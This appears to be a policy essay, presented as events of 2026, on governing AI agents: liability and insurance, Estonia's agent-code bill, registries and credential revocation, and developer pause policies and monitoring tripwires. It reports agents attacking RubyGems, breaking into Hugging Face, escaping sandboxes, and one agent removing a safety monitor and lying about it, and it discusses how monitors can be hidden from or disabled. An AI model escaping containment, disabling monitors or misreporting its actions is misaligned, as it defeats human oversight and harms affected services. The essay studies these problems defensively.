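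Insurers usually respond by raising prices, capping total payouts, passing part of the risk to other insurers, or excluding it. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Such limits are sensible for each insurer, but they may leave losses uncovered when many agents fail at once.

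### Paying for safeguards in advance

Supporters of liability can reply that the money companies spend beforehand, because they fear having to pay, is what matters, not the payment after the harm. Hawley made this argument at the hearing, predicting that AI companies would attend more closely to how they develop and train their models if they knew they would be liable. If that spending produces a reliable off switch, liability will have helped in a sudden break even if no court acts in time.

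Unlike the precaution in the earlier example, an off switch reduces the size of a harm rather than its probability. Suppose it also costs $2m a year and would cut a $500m harm to $100m, with the probability still at 1%. It would reduce expected harm by $4m, the same as before. But the firm with $100m would lose everything in either case, so it would gain nothing from the off switch.

Compulsory insurance could change this. If every firm had to carry $500m of cover, and the insurer could check each firm's safeguards and price them accurately, the safeguard would save the firm money by lowering its premium. The table shows how much each kind of firm saves in a year, before subtracting the $2m cost of the safeguard.

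| Safeguard | Chance of being liable | Firm that can pay $500m | Firm with $100m and no insurance | Firm with $100m and compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the harm rarer | 90% | $3.6m | $0.72m | $3.6m |
| Makes the harm rarer | 40% | $1.6m | $0.32m | $1.6m |
| Makes the harm smaller | 90% | $3.6m | $0 | $3.6m |
| Makes the harm smaller | 40% | $1.6m | $0 | $1.6m |

With insurance, the small firm behaves like the rich one and buys either safeguard when the chance of being liable is 90%. At 40%, no firm buys either. Compulsory insurance therefore solves the problem of firms that can't pay, but not of harm that victims can't trace, because an insurer owes nothing when its customer is not liable.

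It also leaves the insurer with the correlated losses. Keith's panel discussed a model from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, to contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide roughly $16bn. The pool works because an accident at one reactor leaves the owners of the others able to pay. There are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, and a flaw shared by several of their models could expose most of the pool's members to claims at once. A government guarantee could fill the gap, but taxpayers would then bear the largest losses. Developers would also have less reason to prevent those losses unless they paid for the guarantee according to their risk.

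The July breach is one real test of whether liability makes companies careful, and the result is not encouraging. Negligence law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already applied in June, and AB 316 had been in force for six months, yet OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert. The test is imperfect because the company had good reason to doubt that a court would find it liable, and the Accountability Act is meant to reduce that doubt. But an engineer deciding at night whether to stop a run is unlikely to be thinking about damages. Liability would have had to work earlier, by giving managers a reason to adopt a rule like the 30-minute pause that OpenAI introduced after the breach.

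Murphy also wants executives to face prison. Unlike damages, a prison sentence doesn't depend on how much money the company has. The threat of prison may be the only part of the bill that would worry the managers of a firm with $100m. But prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Keith's panellists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. As agents become harder to trace, convictions would probably become rare before successful civil claims did.

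## Agent registration and Estonia's agent code

Liability weakens when victims can't trace an agent to the person or company behind it. A register of agents could help by linking each agent to someone responsible for it. In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that Estonia would be the first country to give AI agents official digital identities. By October the plan had shrunk to an optional code for private individuals, and some experts were calling it dangerous.

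### Estonia's draft

People already let agents deal with the Estonian state. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* mentions an e-resident who uses Anthropic's Claude to do business with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He only occasionally enters a code in Smart-ID, the app that proves who he is. The tax authority presumably can't tell him from Claude. Under the draft law he could register a second code, the agent code, which would let a website tell him from the software acting for him.

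The original plan also covered agents that act for companies and organisations, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) adds that owners would be able to limit an agent's powers, for example to viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a fixed amount.

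The minister for economic affairs, Liina Vahtras, has since left companies out, so at first only private individuals will be able to register an agent, and only one each. The codes will go into a central database that shows which agent acts for whom. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* explains that the agent gets no personal code of its own and that the person remains responsible for what it does.

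These limits keep the trial small, but they exclude the agents that caused the most trouble in 2026, which belonged to a company. "One agent" is also hard to define. *How to Count AIs* opens with a user who lets an app speed up her home internet, and the app starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other developers. If they all used her code, a website couldn't tell which of them it was dealing with, and if only one did, the rest would be unregistered.

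Officials and outside experts had 12 days to comment on the draft, according to *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) in the business newspaper Äripäev. Only the Government Office approved it by the deadline, and no ministry did. Äripäev describes the other ministries as silent until the last moment, so the missing approvals don't amount to refusals. But the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate criticised the draft.

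The most serious objection came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments and recommended against approving the bill in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registering an agent achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a way to prove its identity and sign documents that is as secure as an Estonian ID card with its PIN codes. If someone gave all their authorisations to an agent with weaker protection, a thief who stole the agent's credentials could do anything the owner can.

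Ansper is right about an agent with full powers. But some people already give agents their credit card details, and a weakly protected code that only allowed an agent to read phone bills would be safer than that. The risk therefore depends on whether the June plan's limits on agents' powers are kept and whether services enforce them.

Vahtras answered that the law merely creates an option. She said that if her technical working group finds that agents can't have their own means of authentication and signing, nothing happens and the cost to the state is minimal. She wants the law first because, in her experience, legislation often holds up new technology. Her answer doesn't address Ansper's case, in which people do use the code and the protection is weak, because it assumes that nobody uses the code.

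Vahtras hoped to get the amendments to the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, by early November. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. There are no reports yet of a reading in the Riigikogu.

### From issuing a code to revoking it

A working identity system for agents needs six steps. In the table, an Estonian called Mari has an agent that files her tax return.

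| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | An authority gives the agent a code and a secret key | The tax office has nothing to ask for |
| Bind | The authority checks who Mari is and records that she answers for the agent | The code leads to a false name or to nobody |
| Present | The agent proves to the tax office that it holds the key | Anyone who has seen the code can copy it |
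| Verify | The tax office checks the proof and what Mari has allowed the agent to do | A forged code works as well as a real one |
| Log | The tax office records which agent did what | Nobody can later connect the harm to the code |
| Revoke | The authority cancels the code and the tax office stops accepting it | A stolen or defecting agent keeps its access |

Estonia's draft deals mainly with issuing and binding, the steps that need a law. Cybernetica's objection is about the presenting step. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from Estonia's Information System Authority, describes the agency's separate project to verify agents' authority and make their actions traceable. All the parts of a full system may therefore exist one day, but the law will come before the technology that makes it useful.

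### Tracing the RubyGems attack

A victim without such a system has to work backwards from any traces the agents left. In May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers publish software packages for Ruby. The first arrived on 5 May and most came on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*.

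The packages exploited RubyDoc.info, a service that automatically builds documentation for the packages people upload to RubyGems. Instructions inside the packages made RubyDoc.info's servers download documents from British government websites, such as information on council meetings. The agents then published the results on RubyGems as new packages. They also tried to steal other users' keys through a flaw that RubyGems didn't discover until July. RubyGems has found no evidence that anyone succeeded, though the researchers who later studied the attack can't rule it out.

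On 11 September, four months after the flood, a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective attributed it to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists the clues. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or gave it as their author. The agents behind the flood had opened 49 of the same files as the agents that posted on the dormant German wiki, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading tool that the wiki agents had used heavily. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing clue, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

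OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) adds that this happened during a training run. In the statement news outlets quoted, OpenAI didn't mention the attempt to steal keys and said its review was continuing. The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. As Willison points out, OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its logs or found it and not disclosed it.

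The attribution took skilled investigation and luck. The agents had more or less labelled their packages, and the researchers had a confirmed case to compare them with. An agent trying to avoid detection could easily have left out the label.

If the agents had presented a credential traceable to OpenAI, RubyGems could have called the company on 11 May, exactly two months before agents broke into Hugging Face. It could also have blocked only OpenAI's agents. Instead, it suspended all new account registrations for four days, which shut out people as well. But the agents had just opened accounts, and nothing would have stopped them from doing so without a credential. A register of agents would have helped only if RubyGems had refused or restricted every account without a credential, including those of humans.

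### A federal registry, standards and a new kind of company

Proposals in the United States differ mainly in why anyone would register an agent or check its credentials.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that it would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The draft's full name includes the words "Access" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer", which suggests that registered agents would get a right to use large platforms. If so, a shopping agent's deployer would have a good commercial reason to register. A deployer whose agents avoid platforms or break into them would have no such reason, so the registry would be better at protecting consumers than at finding intruders.

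The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill in Congress, relies on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A standard lets a bank in Ohio check a credential issued by a company in Oregon without the two first agreeing on a method, but it doesn't record who owns which agent. NIST's standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so this approach depends on who makes them compulsory.

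Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. OAuth, which lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password, issues tokens that a service can limit and cancel. An extension from 2020 allows a token to name both the user and the software acting for them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for bots to sign their requests to websites. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for agents and asked for comments on how to identify them and authorise what they do. The technology is less settled when one agent hands work to another company's agent, which hands it to a third. A signature proves that an agent holds a key, but someone still has to check who is responsible for the key.

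*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the think tank CEPS, argues that digital identity has always rested on the assumption that only humans and organisations act online, and that the EU must start building a separate identity system for agents.

*How to Count AIs* makes the most far-reaching proposal, the "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each action would need a digital certificate to count legally as the A-corp's. The human owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents.

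This design gives the other side of a deal a strong reason to check for a certificate, because a supplier that accepts an order without one may have no contract to enforce. A legal duty to check would also cover dealings where nobody expects to enforce anything, such as opening a free account, and would have required RubyGems to check.

The A-corp is also supposed to help the law tell one agent from another, which *How to Count AIs* calls "thick" identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human, which doesn't help much when the human had no idea what the agent was doing. In that case lawmakers may want to penalise the agent itself, which requires thick identity. The proposal relies on the agents' self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and A-corps would own both. A managing agent would therefore give control only to agents that share its goals, and A-corps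 whose managing agents chose badly would go broke. In the long run, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single actor that the threat of damages can deter.

The claim that agents will need an A-corp to get resources is the weak point. In July, OpenAI's agents worked from somebody else's cloud workspace. An agent that breaks into a server can use its computing power without owning it or needing the server's owner to recognise a certificate. The certificate makes honest trade traceable, which is valuable, but victims of an intrusion can't use it to trace the intruder unless the intruder presents it.

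### How a register loses coverage

Against gradual erosion, a register mainly helps keep responsibility traceable as the number of agents grows. The number of entries is a poor measure of whether it is doing so. Suppose a country has 100,000 agents and 90% of them are registered. If the number of registered agents then grows by 20% a year while the number of unregistered ones doubles, the register gains entries every year but covers a shrinking share of agents.

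| | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 90,000 | 155,520 | 223,949 |
| Unregistered agents | 10,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Share on the register | 90% | 66% | 41% |

The office that runs the register could truthfully report record registrations every year and still have no list of unregistered agents.

Entries also go out of date, because owners sell businesses or replace their agents and forget to tell anyone. Services stop checking entries too. A shop that has checked a million credentials without finding a bad one may decide that the check only slows down its customers. Suppose that 95% of entries are correct at the start and services check and log the code in 90% of dealings, and that five years later these figures are 70% and 50%. The share of agents' actions that a victim could trace through the register then falls from 77% to 14%.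 In the earlier example of strict liability, a solvent firm bought a precaution only if its chance of being held liable was above 50%. A well-maintained register could keep the chance above that level. If the register were neglected, victims would have to search for traces, as the Nightingale Collective did.

A government can also remove most of a register's coverage. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a register of company owners that Congress had created four years earlier. The exemption applied to nearly all the companies the law had covered.

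Coverage should rise instead if banks, tax offices and large shops all refuse unregistered agents, because an honest deployer would then have little use for one. But the first shop to refuse them would lose sales to shops that still accept them, so a rule requiring refusal probably has to apply to all these organisations from the same day. Estonia's bill has no such rule. Vahtras stresses that the bill creates no obligation for any person or service provider, so the people who register will mostly be those who were already willing to answer for their agents.

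Two cheap measures would slow the decay. Codes could expire every year unless the owner confirms the details, which would clear out dead entries. A regulator could also send its own unregistered test agents to a sample of services each month and publish how many let them in. This would directly test whether services check for registration, so the regulator could find gaps before an incident exposed them.

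### Revoking thousands of credentials at once

In a sudden break, a register is useful because the authority can stop an agent by cancelling its code. The authority can cancel the codes of all agents that run on a faulty model only if the register records which model each agent uses. As Vahtras describes it, the Estonian database would link agents to people, so officials could find Mari's agent but not all the agents that share its fault. Keeping the record of models up to date would be a nuisance, since a deployer can switch models in an afternoon.

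Revoking an agent's credential ends its access to a service only when that service next checks whether the credential is valid. If services check once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, a revoked agent keeps its access for 12 hours on average. OpenAI's agents took about that long to spread through Hugging Face.

Partial checking can leave many agents with access. Suppose 70,000 defecting agents each have access to five services, and each service has a 90% chance of checking live, independently of the others. The chance that all five shut out a given agent is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 28,700 agents would keep access to at least one service. To get that number below the 500 agents that the teams in the clearing model could handle, each service would have to check live about 99.86% of the time.

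The web has tried something similar with certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine. When a browser couldn't reach the server that listed cancelled certificates, it usually accepted the site's certificate anyway, because blocking the page would have annoyed users. An attacker who could block access to that server could therefore keep using a stolen certificate. The industry has responded mainly by shortening how long certificates last, and it plans to cut the maximum to 47 days by 2029.

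Agent credentials could last for an hour. The authority could then stop an agent by refusing to renew its credential, and services could check the expiry time without contacting anyone. But a failure at the authority would also stop every legitimate agent within the hour. Hospitals and power companies would want exceptions for their agents, and those agents would be the hardest to stop.

Estonia has experience with mass revocation. On 30 August 2017, researchers warned Estonia of a flaw in the chips of its ID cards that could let an attacker impersonate the holder. On the night of 3 November, 65 days later, the government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. It had reasons to wait, because people needed the cards to use public services, engineers had to prepare an update first, and officials knew of no actual attack. Still, preparation and the decision took up nearly all of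 the 65 days, since the suspension itself took only one night.

Even when revocation works perfectly, agents can still get into systems in other ways. In July, OpenAI's agents used leaked logins, which cancelling an agent code would not disable. The agent that got into the Medicare website used no account at all. Revocation also leaves the agent running, so it can look for another route until someone stops the model or the machine. Revocation therefore works best against agents that do ordinary business under their own credentials, such as a fleet of purchasing agents that suddenly starts ordering the wrong goods.

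### Privacy and cost

*How to Count AIs* draws a comparison between tying agents to humans and the know-your-customer rules in finance, which require banks to identify their clients. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long opposed those rules. It argues that they let the government look at people's finances without a warrant, and that they cost banks and their customers a great deal while catching few criminals. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and nearly all of them concerned people who were never convicted.

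An agent register could be more intrusive than a bank's files. If the tax office, a clinic and a dating site each check with the register that Mari's agent is valid, the register's logs will show that she has used all three. A system with live checks would collect this information even if nobody planned to use it.

Supporters can answer part of this with better design. A car's number plate identifies the car to everyone, but only some authorities can look up the owner. An agent code could work the same way, with the name available to a court or to a victim who can show harm. Credentials that expire after an hour also help, because the service can check the signature itself and the register shows only that the agent is still in use. A register of agents also doesn't need the duty to report suspicious behaviour, the part of the banking rules that produces millions of reports. Cato could fairly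 reply that a legislature can add such a duty once the register exists.

The cost of registration depends heavily on what counts as an agent. If it costs $5 to check who is responsible, checking 10,000 deployers costs $50,000. Checking 10 million short-lived agents costs $50m, and many would finish their work before the check was complete. Registering deployers and letting them issue credentials to their own agents makes more sense. The authority then relies on each deployer's records, which may be as incomplete as OpenAI's list of model copies was in July.

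Privacy design gives less protection to people who don't use agents. To keep out unregistered agents, a site like RubyGems has to ask every new user to prove that they are human or a registered agent, and volunteers who publish software under a pseudonym may leave. A milder rule would limit unidentified accounts to, say, five packages a day. The agents in May would then have needed at least 200 accounts to upload 2,000 packages in two days. That would have slowed them down only if RubyGems had also made it hard to open accounts in bulk.

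## Threshold-triggered pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Cancelling an agent's credential leaves the agent running, so someone may still have to stop the model behind it. The developer can do that before anyone else, and in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to hold back models that became too dangerous. Such a promise, or tripwire, needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, someone to take the measurement, a promised response, and someone able to enforce the promise.

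A fuse combines all five in a piece of wire that melts and breaks the circuit when the current is too high, whatever the householder wants. Under a company's own safety policy, the company that wants to train the model also chooses the quantity and the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether to keep its promise to pause.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first AI company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy linked levels of model capability to the safeguards each level would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

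Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a list of goals. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to develop an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 2027. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such gaps. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. The goal had a clear test and a date, but it wasn't a tripwire because Anthropic didn't have to stop anything if it missed the date.

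Anthropic argued that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful developers set the pace. It also said the thresholds had proved hard to apply, because tests could show that a model was close to one without settling whether it had crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He admits that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI cautiously defends the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep.

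Many in the AI safety community are unconvinced, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes their criticism of the company as mounting. They have a good case that the commitment to pause has itself weakened. A pledge that a company would break under pressure may not stop a training run, but breaking it is a public event that journalists and legislators can react to. Without the pledge, Anthropic can pass the same level of danger without breaking a promise.

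Later revisions have strengthened outside scrutiny. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, in April, the trust that helps oversee the company can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. These changes make the measurement of risk more trustworthy, but Anthropic still decides how to respond to the results.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice this and then stop. The objection is fair, because Amodei says what Anthropic would do but not what would be measured, what level would trigger the stop, or who would do the measuring.

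California could enforce pause commitments under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Developers can change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law.

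### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the current version, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

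On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework obliged the company to slow down, and this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.

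The framework deserves some credit because OpenAI acted on a suspicion, 25 days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company had by 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

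OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it Critical, and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The framework permits a release once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judged that they did. That judgment may have been right, but OpenAI was also deciding whether to sell its most capable model. It had also announced on 18 August, less than two weeks after the threshold first affected Astra, that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a rewrite was already under way. OpenAI wants the new version to cover more of the training process, which would make it stricter.

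### What caused the pauses of 2026

Most of the year's pauses were not triggered by a preset threshold. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and the doubts about Astra as reasons to slow down, but OpenAI later tied the pause to the breach.

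OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It had meanwhile halted the rollout of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

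Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

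| What stopped | Announced in 2026 | Cause | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | Preset threshold | Varied by task; many were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 18 August | July breach | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | July breach and possible Critical threshold | Until 28 August |
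| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | September | Agent reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended |
| Anthropic's main training of its next model | 30 November | Company's judgement, no incident | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | 30 November | Company's judgement | Open-ended |

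The companies made all seven decisions themselves. A preset threshold clearly caused only one of them and may have contributed to another. Anthropic's delays show that a company can pause without a pledge or a disaster, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of version 3.0. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the delays from its policy or insisted on them.

### Growth too slow to trip an alarm

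Thresholds for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, but detecting gradual erosion requires a threshold based on agents' actual behaviour. If that threshold is badly chosen, it may never be triggered. For example, if a developer counts 100 unauthorised actions per million agent runs and that rate grows by 5% a month, it will reach 323 after two years.

The developer's rule is to investigate if the count rises by 25% in a quarter. Growth of 5% a month adds up to 15.8% a quarter, so it would never trigger an investigation. The same is true of any steady growth below about 7.7% a month. At 7% a month, the count would grow fivefold in two years without exceeding the quarterly limit.

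Comparing the count with a fixed baseline solves this. If the count starts at 100 and grows 5% a month, a rule that triggers when it doubles will do so in month 15, when the count is 208. But if the developer resets the baseline to the latest figure every January, the rule never triggers, because the count grows only 80% in a year. Resetting can seem sensible because last year's figures come from older models, and developers may not want to compare against them indefinitely.

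A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can go off much sooner. It adds up small excesses over the baseline, so several slightly bad months can add up to as much as one terrible month. The developer chooses an allowance for ordinary variation, say 5, and a limit, say 50. Each month it subtracts 105 (the baseline of 100 plus the allowance) from the count and adds the result to a running total, which is set to zero whenever it would otherwise be negative.

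| Month | Count | Count minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 115.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 121.6 | 16.6 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 127.6 | 22.6 | 55.2 |

The alarm goes off in month 5, ten months before the doubling rule. If the true level stays at 100 and monthly counts are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10, a false alarm occurs about once in 78 years on average. A cruder rule that fires whenever a single month exceeds 120 would catch the growth in month 4, but would give a false alarm about once every 44 months.

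Real violation counts also depend on how closely a developer monitors its agents. OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring in August, so it would probably have found more violations afterwards even if its agents' behavior had not changed. A developer in that position should run the new monitor on a sample of old logs and recalculate the baseline from the results. An alarm of this kind should trigger an investigation with a deadline and an outside reader, because a slow rise leaves time to find out what it means, while an immediate pause makes more sense for a sudden break.

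### Checks at release and checks all the time

A developer that tests a model only before release learns nothing about what the model does during training or after customers start using it. The internal model that did most of the damage in July would never have reached such a test. For a model on sale, if releases are 90 days apart and a defection starts at a random time, the next test is 45 days away on average. At the 20% daily growth of the clearing model, one defecting agent would become about 3,700 by then, if it had enough computers to run on. The number of agents would grow by less than 1% in an hour.

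OpenAI now monitors continuously, using detectors that check a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI says this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In research, serious alerts go to staff, who follow the 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI adopted after the July breach. For Astra's customers, the monitor itself stops the task. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but software connected directly to the model has no such option.

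The automatic stop is faster because it doesn't wait for an engineer, but false alarms limit how much it can safely stop. Out of a million tasks a day, perhaps ten are real defections. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless tasks will stop about 1,010 tasks, 99% of them harmless. That is tolerable if each stop delays a customer by a minute, but if each flag shut down the whole model, it would hardly ever run.

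A second tripwire can count flags per hour. At 1,010 flags a day, the average is about 42 an hour. If flags are independent, the hourly count would almost never exceed 100 by chance, so a developer could set the model to stop automatically above that number. The usual false alarms wouldn't trigger a stop, but the tripwire would still react within the hour if thousands of copies defected together. A faulty software update could also cause a burst of flags, so the developer would need a quick way to restart the model.

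Continuous monitoring fails if the agents can switch it off. OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported them.

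A sensible precaution is to run the monitor on machines that the agents can't reach and to stop the agents whenever its signal disappears. Otherwise, a monitor that an agent has disabled looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Trains have a similar safeguard, a handle or pedal that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

### When the measure runs out

Thresholds also fail when a test becomes too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws. A successor twice as capable would also score 100%, so no threshold on that test could separate the two. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. That helps, but OpenAI now has to decide which score on the new version corresponds to the old threshold.

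A score of zero can also miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. In one simulated setting, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, which is a large improvement. But if OpenAI had run 300 tests, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 100 attempts among 10,000 agents given similar tasks. The result also does not show how Astra behaves if it recognises that it is being tested.

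On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text, which should stay useful for longer. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and a lower figure means better prediction. On a collection of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

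In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models each have a total error of 1,000 on the same passage, one that splits it into 1,300 tokens scores 0.77, while one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.67. Only the second would break a limit that forbids scores below 0.7. Dividing the error by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

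Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing the limit. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's follow-up essay of 30 November doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

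### Rivals and outside evaluators

OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This uncertainty can prevent a pause even when every developer would prefer one. For example, a pause might be worth 5 to a company in avoided risk, but the company would lose 2 if its rival also paused and 10 if the rival carried on and took its customers. The company would then expect to gain from pausing only if it thought the chance of its rival pausing was above 62.5%. Someone who could credibly raise that estimate from 50% to 70% would change the decision without imposing a fine.

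Anthropic's new waiting period suggests that the pressure is strong. Amodei wants every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends, though it may lengthen the wait. But The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence about lost customers, but investors evidently didn't treat the delays as a disaster.

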